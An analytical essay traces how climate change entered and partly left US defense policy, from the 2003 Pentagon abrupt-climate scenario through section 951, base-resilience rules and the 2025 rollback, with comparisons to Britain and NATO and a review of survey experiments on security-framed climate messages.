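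Some journalists noticed the problem almost at once. Salon's *Rumsfeld's weather report* (2004), a follow-up to its own item on the "secret" report, pointed readers to the earlier *Fortune* article. But the claim of a cover-up spread faster than the correction. On February 24, AFP (2004) repeated from London the claim that defense chiefs had hidden the report for four months.

*The Observer* had also made it a story about President Bush, who had rejected the Kyoto Protocol and faced an election in November. Bob Watson, chief scientist at the World Bank, asked, "Can Bush ignore the Pentagon?" The newspaper reported that scientists unhappy with Bush intended to make sure John Kerry, his likely opponent, used the report in the campaign. By then, any official who praised the study would have seemed to be taking sides against the president.

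Marshall replied within two days. "Although there is significant scientific evidence on this issue," he said, "much of what this study predicts is still speculation" (AFP, *Pentagon downplays report on climate change that it commissioned*, 2004). The Associated Press cut the first half of the sentence, which made him sound more dismissive. Marshall's spokesman told the agency that the study had not fully met Marshall's needs and would not go to Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary. He also said that the consultants had finished it that month, although its title page is dated October 2003.

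The consultants also gave mixed signals about how likely the scenario was. Randall told *The Observer* that it might already be too late and that the collapse "could start tomorrow." In Borenstein (2004), *Climate change could cause global woe*, he called it "an unlikely event" and said that the Pentagon often thinks about the unthinkable, "and that's all this was." In the same article, Schwartz said it could happen within five to fifteen years and compared the exercise to planning in 1983 for the end of the Soviet Union.

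The study had a warmer reception in Congress. Grist's *Apocalyptic Pentagon report on global warming could spur action on Capitol Hill* (2004) called the secrecy claim an error and quoted an adviser to Senator Joe Lieberman, who was trying to revive a bill to limit emissions. The adviser welcomed "a powerful new voice" in the debate. NRDC's *Global Warming and Sudden Climate Change* reports that in March the Senate Commerce Committee approved $60 million for research on abrupt climate change. The study may have helped, but the National Academy of Sciences had already warned about abrupt change in 2002, and the consultants drew on that warning.

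### After the dates had passed

In 2004, opponents of climate policy readily treated the study as a thought experiment. The Fraser Institute's *Climate Alarmists Misrepresent Pentagon Report* described it as "readiness planning" and blamed Greenpeace and the newspapers for presenting it as science. The institute pointed out that none of the study's seven recommendations called for cutting emissions.

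Sixteen years later, skeptics used the study in the opposite way. PJ Media's *Egg on Their Faces* (2020) listed the study's dated events, including Russia joining the European Union, as failed predictions. Its headline added a nuclear war that the consultants had not predicted. A blogger at Fabius Maximus wrote that he could find no climate scientist who had condemned the study, but Broecker had condemned it in *Science* within two months of the *Observer* story. According to Daily Kos' *New Decade of Denial Begins With Same Old Dishonesty*, the item reached Breitbart and the opinion pages of the *Wall Street Journal*. Daily Kos also blamed *The Observer* for first presenting the scenario as a prediction.

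The damage spread to other work. Power Line's *The Cartoonish Climate Crusade* (2019) used the old headline to mock newer Pentagon reports on climate change, and suggested that the officials behind them were protecting their budgets. The dates made the mockery easy, because even a critic who knew no oceanography could see that Britain did not have a Siberian climate in 2020. Schwartz and Randall had written that their event might begin "this year or many years in the future," so they could have labeled the columns "year 5" and "year 10" without losing anything planners needed.

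### Three futures instead of one

The think tanks that took up the subject in 2007 had studied this episode. *The Age of Consequences* (Campbell, Gulledge and colleagues, 2007) reported on a year of meetings between climate scientists and security specialists. The Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Center for a New American Security ran the project. Participants included a former CIA director, the president of the National Academy of Sciences and Sherri Goodman, who was organizing the generals' board at the same time.

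They set out three cases. In the expected case, the world warms by 1.3°C by 2040. In the severe case, the climate reacts much more strongly to the same amount of carbon than the models predicted, and the world warms by 2.6°C by 2040. In the catastrophic case, warming reaches 5.6°C by 2100 and the polar ice sheets on land shrink rapidly. For each case, a security expert worked out the consequences. The first two cases cover about thirty years, a military planning horizon like the one the generals' board had used.

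A reader who rejected the third case could still plan for the first, which John Podesta and Peter Ogden, in their chapter on it, called "the least we ought to prepare for." Schwartz and Randall had offered only one future, so anyone who found it incredible had nothing to plan from. Officials can also compare measures across the three graded cases. If a measure such as stockpiling food aid makes sense in all of them, officials don't have to decide which case to believe. However, the executive summary gives the cases names and temperatures but no probabilities, so it offers little help with a measure that would be useful only in the worst case.

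In the severe case, war between nations over resources is likely, nuclear war is possible, and the social consequences extend to "outright chaos." One participant compared unchecked climate change to the world of *Mad Max*, "only hotter, with no beaches." The project still received a respectful hearing. Lennon (2007), in *The Foreign Policy and National Security Implications of Global Climate Change*, presented it to a House subcommittee in September, before publication. Common Dreams (2007) quoted Kurt Campbell's prediction that global warming would "quickly become the defining issue of our age," and noted that Al Gore and the UN's climate panel had just won the Nobel Peace Prize. It is harder to show that the project changed any Pentagon plans.

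### The middle of the range

The first formal assessment by the intelligence agencies followed in June 2008. It remained classified, but Thomas Fingar, chairman of the National Intelligence Council, described it to two House committees in *National Intelligence Assessment on the National Security Implications of Global Climate Change* (Fingar, 2008). He said that his analysts had assumed, without evaluating the science, that the climate would follow a middle projection from the UN panel's latest report, and had asked what this would mean for American interests by 2030. With help from the Naval Postgraduate School, they combined the projection with data on water scarcity and on people living near the sea to judge how well each country would cope.

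Fingar explained in a footnote that the paths for future emissions hardly diverge in their effects for the first 20 to 25 years, so a high or low path would have given much the same 2030 as the middle projection. A bigger uncertainty was how strongly the climate would respond to a given amount of carbon, which separated the severe case from the expected one in *The Age of Consequences*. An assessment built mainly on one middle projection reveals little about that uncertainty or about the sudden collapse of an ocean current.

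The findings were correspondingly modest. Fingar's analysts judged that climate change alone was unlikely to cause any state to fail by 2030, though it would worsen poverty, social tensions and weak government. They considered conflict within states more likely than between them. They thought the United States might gain slightly for a few decades because crop yields would rise. Fingar also admitted that the science lacked the detail they wanted on individual countries.

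Congress still split along party lines. Weisshaar (2008), in *Sparks Fly at Joint Hearing on National Intelligence Assessment*, reported that Republicans and Democrats argued over whether the assessment was an achievement or a distraction from threats such as terrorism. Both parties wanted it declassified, the Democrats so that agencies and businesses could prepare, and the Republicans because they thought analysts using only public information had added nothing new. The cautious scenario did not win over people who disliked the subject, but this time the responsible official defended the work in public and announced three follow-up studies, covering particular countries, the security effects of policies to limit warming, and relations between the major powers.

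Fingar could do that partly because the document was an assessment, which is more speculative than the better-known National Intelligence Estimate, according to *Classified National Intelligence Assessment on Climate Change Presented Today* (Whitelaw, 2008). Marshall had used the word "speculation" to distance himself from a study, but the intelligence agencies had a standard product for speculative subjects and could put their name to it.

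### What would flood first

Fingar also said that a number of active coastal bases in the continental United States were at "significant and increasing risk" of storm surge damage in the near term. He didn't name the bases or give flood heights. Such a judgment requires an exposure assessment, which starts from the things that could be damaged. An invented base and round numbers can illustrate the method.

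Engineers list what the base cannot do without, such as its electrical substation, fuel pumps and access road, and measure the height at which water would disable each one. They then use local tide gauge records to find how often the sea reaches each height. Suppose the sea reaches the substation about once in 50 years, and floods become half as frequent for every 7.5 centimeters of extra height.

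If the sea rises by 7.5 centimeters, the most that Fingar's analysts expected by 2030, every flood is 7.5 centimeters higher. Floods that used to stop just short of the substation now reach it, so it floods about once in 25 years instead of once in 50. A rise of 30 centimeters doubles the frequency four times, to about once in three years. In general, if the sea rises by *r* centimeters, the interval between floods at this base is 50 ÷ 2^(*r*/7.5) years. A small rise in the average sea level can therefore greatly increase the damage.

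The last step is to compare the average yearly flood loss with the price of raising the substation. If each flood does $20 million of damage, the average loss rises from $400,000 a year to $800,000 after the first 7.5 centimeters of sea-level rise, and to $6.4 million after 30 centimeters. Higher floods are rarer, but how much rarer differs from coast to coast, so each base needs its own calculation.

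This method can also handle worst cases. An engineer can put a meter into the formula as easily as 7.5 centimeters, and nobody has to believe the meter is coming to learn which buildings would still work if it did. The extreme case becomes another row in a table, with a decision attached to it. Schwartz and Randall came close to this when they recommended studies of "very specific locations," but they gave no example of one.

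The method is also much narrower than the other three. It can't show whether drought will bring down a government that the United States depends on. An assessment that covers only the base will also leave out the town where the sailors live, and perhaps the power station that supplies the substation. The results are hard to dismiss as alarmist, partly because they exclude most of the worrying effects of climate change.

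### Why the 2003 study failed

There is fairly strong evidence that planners disowned the scenario because of its content. Campbell and colleagues wrote that its implausibility "appears to have made national security planners cautious" about its science and recommendations, and that their own project kept to the scientific consensus for this reason. Campbell had worked in the Pentagon, so he may well have heard this from planners, though he also had a reason to distinguish his project from its predecessor. Marshall's complaint that the study did not meet his needs also suggests that the content was the problem. He had asked whether countries would gain or lose, and the study described a world in which they all lost, some less than others.

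But *The Age of Consequences* is nearly as frightening, and nobody disowned it, even with its severe and catastrophic scenarios. This suggests that extreme content alone doesn't get a study disowned. The comparison is imperfect because this later study also included a milder scenario, and its extreme ones were set further in the future. It also came from private think tanks, so no serving official had to answer for it.

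The order of events suggests that claims of secrecy and suppression prompted Marshall's public statement. The *Fortune* article had been out for weeks when *The Observer* published, and the White House spokeswoman who answered Grist still said she hadn't seen the study. Marshall made his statement only after the claims appeared, and he was responding to them as much as to the study itself. But he may have decided long before that the study was not worth sending to Rumsfeld.

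Politics must have made the study riskier to defend. Even the intelligence agencies' mild assessment met partisan hostility in 2008, though it had no lurid scenario or sensational leak to excuse that reaction. But by then Democrats controlled Congress and had pressed for the work, so Fingar had allies there. If Marshall had defended the study in 2004, he would have been contradicting his own administration during an election campaign. The Nation's *A New Ice Age?* speculated that he, or someone close to him, had given the study to *Fortune* to get around the White House, but offered no evidence.

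Most likely, the scenario's timing and scale left Marshall with little he could defend, and coverage in *The Observer* forced him to say so in the middle of a campaign. Dated records from his office would test this. If he told his staff in the autumn of 2003 that the study was no use, the content was to blame. If someone drafted a cover letter to Rumsfeld in January 2004 and withdrew it after February 22, the publicity mattered more. A message from the White House asking for a statement would point to politics. It would also help to know how many of the office's other speculative studies reached the defense secretary. If most of them went no further than Marshall, this study's failure to reach the secretary needs less explanation.

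### Did it prepare the ground for 2007?

The study arguably made the subject respectable, since a famous Pentagon strategist had paid for it and senators' staff had taken an interest. Some of its recommendations also reappeared later, when the intelligence agencies assessed which countries were most vulnerable and the CNA board asked for studies of particular bases. But these are obvious steps, and the agencies and the board could have arrived at them independently.

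Other evidence suggests that the earlier Pentagon study had little effect inside the government. Fingar traced his assessment to a 2006 review of intelligence priorities and a push from Congress in 2007, and did not mention the study. According to Whitelaw, officials presented his assessment as the government's first analysis of the security threats from global warming. In 2007, Campbell complained of a "surprising and alarming" lack of knowledge about the subject among national security professionals, which would be unlikely if the Pentagon study had educated them three years before.

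The best-documented influence of Schwartz and Randall's study is that Campbell and colleagues treated it as an example of what to avoid. Goodman took part in their discussions, so the generals' board may have learned the same lesson and chosen more cautious language because of it. The board's briefing papers and early drafts from 2006 would show whether its members had read the study, and whether anyone removed a passage because it sounded too much like it.

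## What changed in plans, budgets and rules, and did it last?

In May 2007, a month after the generals' report came out, the House of Representatives approved a climate change clause in its annual defense bill. The Senate passed what appears to be the same wording in October. President Bush vetoed the bill over an unrelated dispute about lawsuits against Iraq, then in January 2008 signed a second version that kept the climate clause as section 951. Over the next 15 years or so, officials turned the clause into directives, building standards and base plans. In 2025 a new defense secretary declared climate change irrelevant to the military's mission, but most of the rules about protecting bases stayed in force under other names.

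### Orders from Congress

Section 951 required the next national security strategy and the next national defense strategy to include guidance for planners on climate change, according to the text circulated that October by CPEO (2007), a group that monitors pollution at military sites. Planners had to assess the risks of projected climate change, update defense plans accordingly and develop the capabilities to reduce future damage. CNAS's *The Climate for Climate Change in the QDR*, a note from one of the think tanks behind *The Age of Consequences*, pointed out that the law also required the 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review to cover climate. Much like the generals, Congress was asking for mentions, assessments and plans.

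The review, released in February 2010, stated that climate change "may act as an accelerant of instability or conflict," a line that Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defense Department Says Climate Change is a Significant Threat to National Security* (2010) put at the top of its summary. Heritage Foundation's *National Security Goes Green* (2010), a commentary from a conservative think tank, called the attention "unprecedented" and counted three pages on the subject out of 105. Both descriptions are fair, since earlier reviews had not treated climate as a major concern. Of the five signs of adoption, the review showed mention and a little assessment.

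The CIA had gone further a few months earlier, in September 2009, when it opened a Center on Climate Change and National Security under Leon Panetta. Senator John Barrasso, a Republican from Wyoming, tried and failed to cut off its funding that autumn. The agency itself closed the center in 2012 and moved the work to analysts who covered energy and economics. Barack Obama was president throughout, so the reversal did not require a hostile government. A later director could close the center by his own decision because that was how Panetta had created it.

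### Roadmaps and a directive

The Pentagon published climate adaptation roadmaps in 2012 and 2014. In the second, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel committed the department to identify the effects of climate change on its work and include them in its planning. This commitment is weak evidence of adoption because it only promised future planning, and auditors had just found that little adaptation planning had reached the bases.

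The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that base officials rarely proposed projects to adapt to climate change because the armed services ranked construction projects by criteria that ignored adaptation. A proposal for a higher seawall, for example, would compete with hangars and barracks for funding but get no credit for addressing climate risk. According to LSU Law's *Climate Change Threats to National Security*, which reproduces the findings, the Defense Department was also collecting data on 7,591 locations worldwide but had not set a completion date. Navy officials told the auditors about a submarine due to be cut in half in a dry dock, where a storm surge could flood its systems with salt water.

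The strongest of the five signs, assigned responsibility, came in January 2016 with the Department of Defense's Directive 4715.21, *Climate Change Adaptation and Resilience* (2016). The directive gave duties to officials across the department, including those who buy weapons and those who command forces abroad.

The directive, *Climate Change Adaptation and Resilience*, was based on an Obama executive order that President Trump revoked in March 2017. Pentagon officials nevertheless issued a new edition in August 2018 with the same title, and it still cited the revoked order as its authority. Whether nobody noticed or nobody minded, the White House was not checking documents at this level.

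### The first Trump administration

On December 12, 2017, Trump signed a defense act in which Congress called climate change "a direct threat to the national security of the United States" (section 335), according to a legislative history by the American Security Project, a think tank. Six days later he published a National Security Strategy that dropped climate change from the list of threats, and the Pentagon's 2018 defense strategy left it out as well.

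Representative Jim Langevin, a Democrat, had added the section in committee, and 46 House Republicans backed it in a divided vote. Legal Planet's *The Story Behind a Political Breakthrough* (2018) found no direct evidence that the Pentagon had lobbied for it but saw strong signs that it had quietly encouraged support. The section's findings quote Trump's defense secretary, James Mattis, on how climate change affects "our security situation," according to Defense One's *Trump Just Signed a Dire Warning about Climate Change* (2017). They also quote Gordon Sullivan, the chairman of the 2007 board, so Republicans who voted for the text could say they were agreeing with generals.

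Section 335 required a report on how vulnerable the military's bases were, and the Department of Defense (2019) delivered it in January 2019 at a cost of about $329,000. Officials chose 79 bases for their importance to military operations and asked the services which hazards each faced now or might face within twenty years. Recurrent flooding already affected 53 bases and might affect 60 within twenty years. The figures were 43 and 48 for drought, and 36 and 43 for wildfire. The services could use whatever data they thought relevant, so the results are closer to a checklist than an exposure assessment.

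The Association of Defense Communities' *Climate Change a Threat to Installations* (2019) noted that none of the 79 installations in the Pentagon's report belonged to the Marine Corps. Four months earlier, a hurricane had wrecked much of Camp Lejeune, one of the Marines' largest bases. EESI (2019), an environmental policy institute, objected that the department had not named the most vulnerable bases, as Congress had instructed, or estimated what any remedy would cost. Glass (2019) reported that House Democrats, who had just won control of the chamber, ordered the Pentagon to redo the report by April 1.

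Meanwhile, the White House considered re-examining whether climate change threatened national security. In February 2019, newspapers reported that William Happer, a physicist on the National Security Council staff, was planning a panel on the question. Happer regarded extra carbon dioxide as good for the planet. Dozens of retired officers and former officials signed a letter of protest. The administration never set up the panel, and Happer left in September.

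Military engineers were making the rules stricter in the same months. GAO's *Climate Resilience* (2019), an audit of 23 bases, reported in June that 15 had considered some effects of extreme weather or climate change in their plans and eight had not. Most had not used projections of future conditions, because nobody had told them which projections to use. The Pentagon accepted all eight of the auditors' recommendations. GAO later recorded what followed:

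- In October 2019, the services changed their planning standard so that every base had to assess its own risks from extreme weather and climate change, and plan for them.
- In February 2020, a Pentagon memo ordered planners and designers to use the department's sea-level projections.
- In September 2020, the services added those projections to their civil engineering standard.

In 2019 Pentagon officials also began building a tool to screen bases for exposure to climate hazards. So the move from assessment into planning, which matters more than any strategy document, sped up under a president who had removed climate change from strategy. The move was still incomplete in March 2021, when the department said it hoped to add projections for other hazards but had no expected date for doing so.

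### What the disasters cost

Hurricane Florence hit the Marine bases in North Carolina in September 2018, and Hurricane Michael hit Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida a month later. In March 2019 a river flooded Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska with an estimated 720 million gallons of water and sewage. KPBS (2019), a public broadcaster in San Diego, put the damage at more than $9 billion in under a year. The figures below for the North Carolina bases come from GAO's 2019 audit, and the rest come from GAO's *Military Installations* (2026).

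| Base | Disaster | Estimated recovery cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tyndall, Florida | Hurricane Michael, 2018 | $4.5 billion through fiscal 2024 |
| Camp Lejeune, Cherry Point and New River, North Carolina | Hurricane Florence, 2018 | $3.6 billion |
| Offutt, Nebraska | River flood, 2019 | $1 billion through fiscal 2024 |
| China Lake, California | Two earthquakes, 2019 | $3.9 billion |
| Naval Base Guam | Typhoon Mawar, 2023 | $2.8 billion |
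| Andersen, Guam | Typhoon Mawar, 2023 | $1.1 billion received, over $9 billion expected |

The first estimate of Tyndall's total cost was about $3 billion. The later figure includes the cost of moving the F-22 training mission to Virginia. The storm damaged every building on the base, about 60 percent of them beyond repair. The $3.6 billion that people often attribute to Camp Lejeune alone covers three installations.

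Congress provided at least $12.53 billion for disaster recovery at military bases between fiscal 2015 and 2024, far more than any report on climate and security led to. But this spending is weak evidence that legislators had accepted climate change as a threat, because Congress rebuilds bases it wants to keep, whatever destroyed them. The government also paid for earthquake recovery at China Lake, which cost nearly as much as hurricane recovery at Tyndall, even though nobody had called earthquakes a threat multiplier.

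Prevention was much harder to fund. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of Military Department Climate Change Assessments and Adaptation Plans* (2023) quoted base officials who believed they would struggle to get money for a climate project without an immediate effect on the mission. GAO had criticized the ranking criteria nine years earlier. After a wildfire in 2016, officials at Vandenberg in California wanted to replace wooden utility poles with concrete ones, but the money went to recovery projects at other bases. Their current plan lists concrete poles as a lesson learned but also describes the continued use of wooden ones.

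The law also favors repairing damage over preventing it. Congress lets the military services pay for some construction out of their operating budgets, up to a yearly limit. In December 2025 it raised the limit for restoring damaged buildings from $100 million to $300 million. Two years earlier, it had raised the comparable limit for projects that make bases more resilient from $100 million to $125 million.

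The reports and studies mattered because they affected how officials spent the recovery money. China Lake had mapped its floodplain in 2012. After the earthquakes, engineers moved the rebuilt facilities out of it, and officials say this helped prevent flooding in a later storm so severe that they expected one like it only once in a thousand years. West Point had no comparable study of its drains when eight inches of rain fell within a few hours in July 2023. Officials wanted the academy working again quickly, and some of the money would expire that September, so they rebuilt the drains to the old specification. They told GAO they would expect the same damage from another such rainfall.

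A disaster can also change a rule without a strategy. After Hurricane Isabel flooded Langley Air Force Base in Virginia in 2003, the base required all new development to stand at least 10.5 feet above sea level, a foot higher than the flood it expected once in 500 years. Officials made this change well before section 951, and the only evidence they needed was how high the water had risen.

The Pentagon was slow to track what extreme weather cost it. In 2017 it rejected a GAO recommendation that bases record these costs, arguing that linking single events to climate change was difficult and not worth the time and money. GAO replied that a base could record repair costs without determining what caused the storm. The department started systematic tracking only in 2024, and its total of more than $15 billion over a decade is still incomplete.

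### Everything at once in 2021

In his first week in office, President Biden signed an executive order that put climate change at the center of foreign and security policy. He ordered a National Intelligence Estimate on the subject, which the generals had requested in 2007, and a climate risk analysis from the Pentagon. Both appeared in October 2021. In the estimate, the intelligence agencies expected the risks to grow through 2040, partly because countries would quarrel over who should cut emissions and how fast. The Pentagon's analysis called for including climate change in strategy, war games and budgets.

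The Pentagon asked for $3.1 billion for work it labeled climate-related in fiscal 2023 and $5.1 billion the year after. These totals overstate how much was new, because they included things the services had other reasons to want, such as backup power and more efficient engines.

Congress also wrote climate change into permanent law in December 2021 through the Department of Defense Climate Resilience Infrastructure Initiative. It requires the secretary of defense to harden critical facilities against extreme weather, plan with neighboring towns and protect training land. By 2022 climate change in American defense policy showed all five signs of adoption. Some rested on presidential orders and others on law, a difference that soon mattered because a new president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

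### The purge of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The Daily Climate's *Trump rolls back several key climate adaptation policies* reports that, for defense, this ended the instruction to consider climate risks in security strategies. In March the intelligence agencies left climate change out of their annual threat assessment, which had regularly included it for more than a decade.

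On March 17 the Department of Defense (2025) issued a two-page memo by its new secretary, Pete Hegseth, that dealt partly with what he called the "climate" distraction. He wrote that climate change considerations "are unrelated to the Department's mission." He ordered all parts of the department to remove references to climate change from their mission statements and barred them from budgeting for climate initiatives in their five-year spending plans. But he preserved a good deal, writing that nothing in the memo should stop the department from assessing the effects of weather on operations, reducing weather-related risks or making bases more resilient.

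*Hegseth* (Waldman, 2025) reported two former officials' views of this exception. Will Rogers, who had advised Biden's Army secretary on climate, said that planning for present weather is not enough because the military designs buildings to last 50 years. He also expected the memo to make career staff more cautious. John Conger, a senior Pentagon official under Obama, said the administration was getting rid of climate "by narrowing both the vocabulary and the definition." Hegseth had also announced $800 million in cuts that week, of which perhaps as much as $100 million had paid for climate-related work, including research into how climate contributes to unrest in Africa.

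In August officials applied the memo to Directive 4715.21 and renamed it *Improving Military Installation and Critical Resources Resilience*. They described the change as administrative, and it mostly was. They replaced references to climate change with "extreme weather" but kept most of the duties. An assistant secretary is still the department's main official for the subject, and commanders must still include it in their plans. Health staff must watch for changes in temperature, rainfall and the spread of disease-carrying insects and other animals. Planners of disaster relief must allow for "increased instability sparked by competition for limited natural resources," which is the threat-multiplier argument, though the directive doesn't use that term. The revision also replaced Obama's revoked order with federal statute as the legal basis, which probably makes the directive harder to cancel.

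The National Security Strategy published in December 2025 rejected climate change and net zero as harmful ideologies. The defense strategy that followed in January 2026 did not mention climate change. This reversal went further than any earlier one. In 2017 the administration had only left the subject out.

### What is left in late 2026

Congress joined in only partly. Trump signed the defense act for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reported that the act cut $1.6 billion from climate-related spending, though earlier budgets had labeled so many things climate-related that the figure doesn't show how much physical work stopped. The Senate passed the act 77 to 20, and Picon (2025), in *NDAA with energy, environment mandates clears Congress*, found it less friendly to climate policy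 than its recent predecessors but still full of provisions on subjects such as resilience and environmental clean-up. Conger (2025), in *Preparing for Disaster*, thought Congress had narrowed its interest to wildfires and disasters that were already disrupting the military.

The permanent laws remain in place. The statute creating the "Climate Resilience Infrastructure Initiative" was still in the U.S. Code under that name at the end of August 2026. Another section requires each base's master plan to discuss risks "projected for the future" from extreme weather, changing sea levels, wildfire and flooding, so officials who follow it have to use projections, whatever they call them. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Drops 'Climate Change' Language While Fortifying Bases* (2026) reports that builders at Tyndall have raised new buildings more than a foot above the ground to keep them dry through 75 years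 of sea-level rise.

The legal duty to include resilience in master plans matters less because few bases have carried it out. It dates from 2020, but by April 2025 only 47 of more than 500 installations had met it, and at least 130 more were working on it that year. Hegseth's memo was only a month old by then, so it can't explain the low number. The Pentagon is also writing a new instruction to replace the planning standard that the services strengthened in 2019, and its text will show whether climate projections remain compulsory in practice.

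"Resilience" is coming to mean something broader. In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress expanded the legal definition to include disruptions to energy and water and hazards caused by people. *90 Days No Help* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an October 2026 plan to use new nuclear reactors and modernized infrastructure so that bases could get through a crisis for 90 days without outside help. The main argument for the plan is the danger of cyberattacks on the power grid. In November the Army released a handbook on coordinating with local agencies before a disaster. *New guide lays out how Army installations can coordinate with local agencies* (Myers, 2026) linked the handbook to a summit on critical infrastructure. A protected power supply is useful in both a flood and a cyberattack, so climate adaptation can benefit from money approved for another reason. But reactors don't protect access roads from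 flooding, and a base that prepares mainly for cyberattacks may neglect its roads.

Congress has not yet settled the defense rules for fiscal 2027. Both armed services committees reported their bills in June 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House version includes help for bases facing severe weather (E&E News, *House NDAA addresses soaring electricity costs*).

People who want the military to do more about climate change have adjusted their language. *El Nino is a threat indicator* (Conger, July 2026) argued that the forecast for a warm phase of the Pacific Ocean gave commanders months of notice, which they rarely get. Conger was presenting a seasonal weather forecast as warning intelligence, which Hegseth's exception for weather-related risks allows.

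Mentions of climate change were therefore the easiest of the five signs to remove. Strategic assessment suffered almost as badly, because intelligence agencies can leave a subject out of their next report. Base planning, repair money and assigned responsibility survived best. They were backed by statutes and protected property that any defense secretary would want to keep. It is hard to tell whether the statutes or the property mattered more, since Congress wrote laws mostly about the things that were easiest to justify.

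### Britain and NATO

Britain went further than the United States in some respects. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence published a strategy on climate change and sustainability, based on a review by a serving lieutenant general, Richard Nugee. It covered preparing the forces for a hotter world and cutting their emissions, which made up about half of the central government's total. The governing party changed in 2024, but there was no purge of climate work. The new government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 concentrated on Russia and rearmament but still treated climate change as a source of instability and of competition in the Arctic. In January 2026 the government published a national security assessment that linked the collapse of ecosystems such as the Amazon rainforest to food shortages, migration and conflict.

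NATO adopted a climate change and security action plan in 2021. Its 2022 Strategic Concept, the alliance's main statement of purpose, called climate change a defining challenge and a "threat multiplier." NATO then published yearly assessments of how climate change affects its operations, and Canada began hosting a specialist center in Montreal. But NATO can do little more than advise on spending and bases, because most of the money and nearly all of the bases belong to the member states.

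The declaration from NATO's summit in The Hague in June 2025 did not mention climate change, but it was very short and left out many other subjects too. It dealt mainly with a promise to spend 5 percent of national income on defense. Up to 1.5 percentage points of that can go to purposes such as protecting infrastructure and improving resilience. An ally might be able to count some flood protection toward this portion, much as an American base can now justify flood protection without referring to the climate.

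### Emission cuts made less progress

The generals of 2007 wanted the United States to help stabilize the climate as well as prepare for the effects. For a while, the military seemed as if it might help with both. Officials wrote in the 2010 review that the department was reducing its energy use partly for operational reasons and partly to cut emissions "in support of U.S. climate change initiatives" (quoted in Inside Climate News, *U.S. Defense Review Boosts Case for National Climate Action*). Supporters of a national limit on emissions used the review to argue for it, but the Senate abandoned the main bill that summer without a vote.

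Adaptation and mitigation (cutting emissions) had different kinds of support inside the Pentagon. A base commander who raises a substation benefits the next time the water rises. If he cuts emissions, the benefit is spread across the world and he can't measure his share, so he needs another reason, such as a smaller fuel bill or fewer convoys. The Department of Defense (2024) defined the two aims separately in its last climate plan under Biden, which probably made it easier for the next administration to keep one and cancel the other.

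The Navy had set some of the most ambitious targets. Fleetwood reports that it planned to buy only zero-emission vehicles by 2035 and to halve emissions from its buildings by 2032, but that the Trump administration has since rescinded the plan. Hegseth's cuts in March 2025 included work on decarbonizing ships. NATO promised in 2022 to cut its emissions as an organization by at least 45 percent by 2030, but the promise excludes its members' ships, aircraft and tanks, which produce most of the alliance's military emissions.

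American law still requires the defense secretary to increase the use of low-emission technology, under the same statute that mandates hardening bases. But the duty applies only where the technology is cost effective over its lifetime, so even full compliance would involve little more than a careful buyer would do anyway.

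## Do a security framing and a military messenger persuade sceptics?

Cutting emissions requires laws as well as orders from a defense secretary, and laws need support from voters, some of whom doubt that humans are warming the planet. Many campaigners hoped the security argument would persuade these voters, since American conservatives tend to care about national security and trust the military. Researchers have tested this in survey experiments since 2010. They randomly assign people to read different messages and then compare the groups' answers, so a large difference is probably due to the messages.

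Experiments on this question have produced conflicting results. A security message can change the beliefs it directly addresses, but it rarely changes support for policy, and in a few experiments it pushed skeptics further away. Almost all the participants were members of the public, so the experiments are much weaker evidence about how to persuade a defense ministry.

### Anger at the Pentagon's review

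The early warning came from an experiment that Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019) later built on in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*. In December 2010, researchers recruited a nationally representative online sample of 1,127 Americans and sorted them by their views on climate change into six groups, from the "Alarmed" to the "Dismissive." Each person read one of three articles of about 610 words, which had the same structure but presented climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. Readers then clicked on every sentence that made them hopeful and every sentence that made them angry.

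Overall, the security article produced the most anger and the least hope, while the health article did the opposite. The Dismissive (14 percent of the sample) were the angriest group, and both they and the "Doubtful" (17 percent) reacted worst to the security article. Two sentences about security angered these groups most. One reported that the Pentagon's latest Quadrennial Defense Review had called global warming a "key issue" likely to harm the country's security. The other described limiting warming as a "win-win" for the climate and for security.

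The researchers offered two explanations for the anger. Skeptics may have felt that someone was using a cause they cared about to promote one they rejected, or they may not have believed the security claim was sincere. In either case, a more credible messenger might have helped.

This result doesn't quite show a boomerang effect, in which a message moves its audience away from the view it was meant to promote, although people often cite it as one. A reader can be annoyed by a sentence without becoming more skeptical, and there was no untreated group for comparison because everyone read a climate article. The Alarmed also reacted most angrily to the security article, presumably for different reasons. The sample was also small, with 161 Dismissive readers spread over three articles, or about 54 for each.

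### Generals, scientists and party leaders

In July 2018, Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland directly tested the messenger's effect on 1,850 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They wrote two appeals for energy efficiency and renewable energy. One warned of migration and of conflict over land and water that could lead to war, and the other warned of coastal flooding, drought and wildfire. They attributed each appeal to military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or nobody, which made ten versions with about 185 readers each.

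Readers of the security appeal believed more strongly that climate change threatened national security if military leaders had signed it than if it was unsigned (p = .04). A difference at least that large would turn up about one time in 25 if the signature had no effect. Military leaders' signature on the environmental appeal also strengthened this belief (p = .01). But their signature on the security appeal did not affect support for renewable energy laws, or beliefs about whether climate change was happening, whether scientists agreed or whether it was a hoax.

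The security appeal did worse when climate scientists signed it than when nobody did. Their signature made readers less supportive of renewable energy laws (p = .04) and less sure that the climate was changing or that scientists agreed about it (p = .01 for each). This backfire effect appeared in the whole sample, not only among skeptics. One possible reason is that readers distrust scientists who talk about war. The appeal had more success when Republican leaders signed it. Republican readers then rated climate research nearly one point less politically motivated on a seven-point scale.

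With eight signed versions and seven questions, Bolsen and colleagues could make 56 comparisons in the full sample, and about three of these would reach p < .05 by chance. They reported nine, so some of the effects are probably real, but a single result at p = .04 is weak evidence. All the signed security appeals are also compared with the same unsigned group, so if that group happened to be unusual, every result for that appeal would be distorted.

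The favorable part of this evidence was repeated most widely. The Center for Climate & Security (2019), a policy institute that promotes attention to the subject, highlighted the finding that military leaders had the strongest average effect on beliefs, although Bolsen and colleagues credited Republican leaders equally. Other researchers later cited the experiment as evidence that military leaders persuade Republicans. The paper reports the military effect for the whole sample and for Democrats, but does not describe one among Republicans, the people the strategy was supposed to reach.

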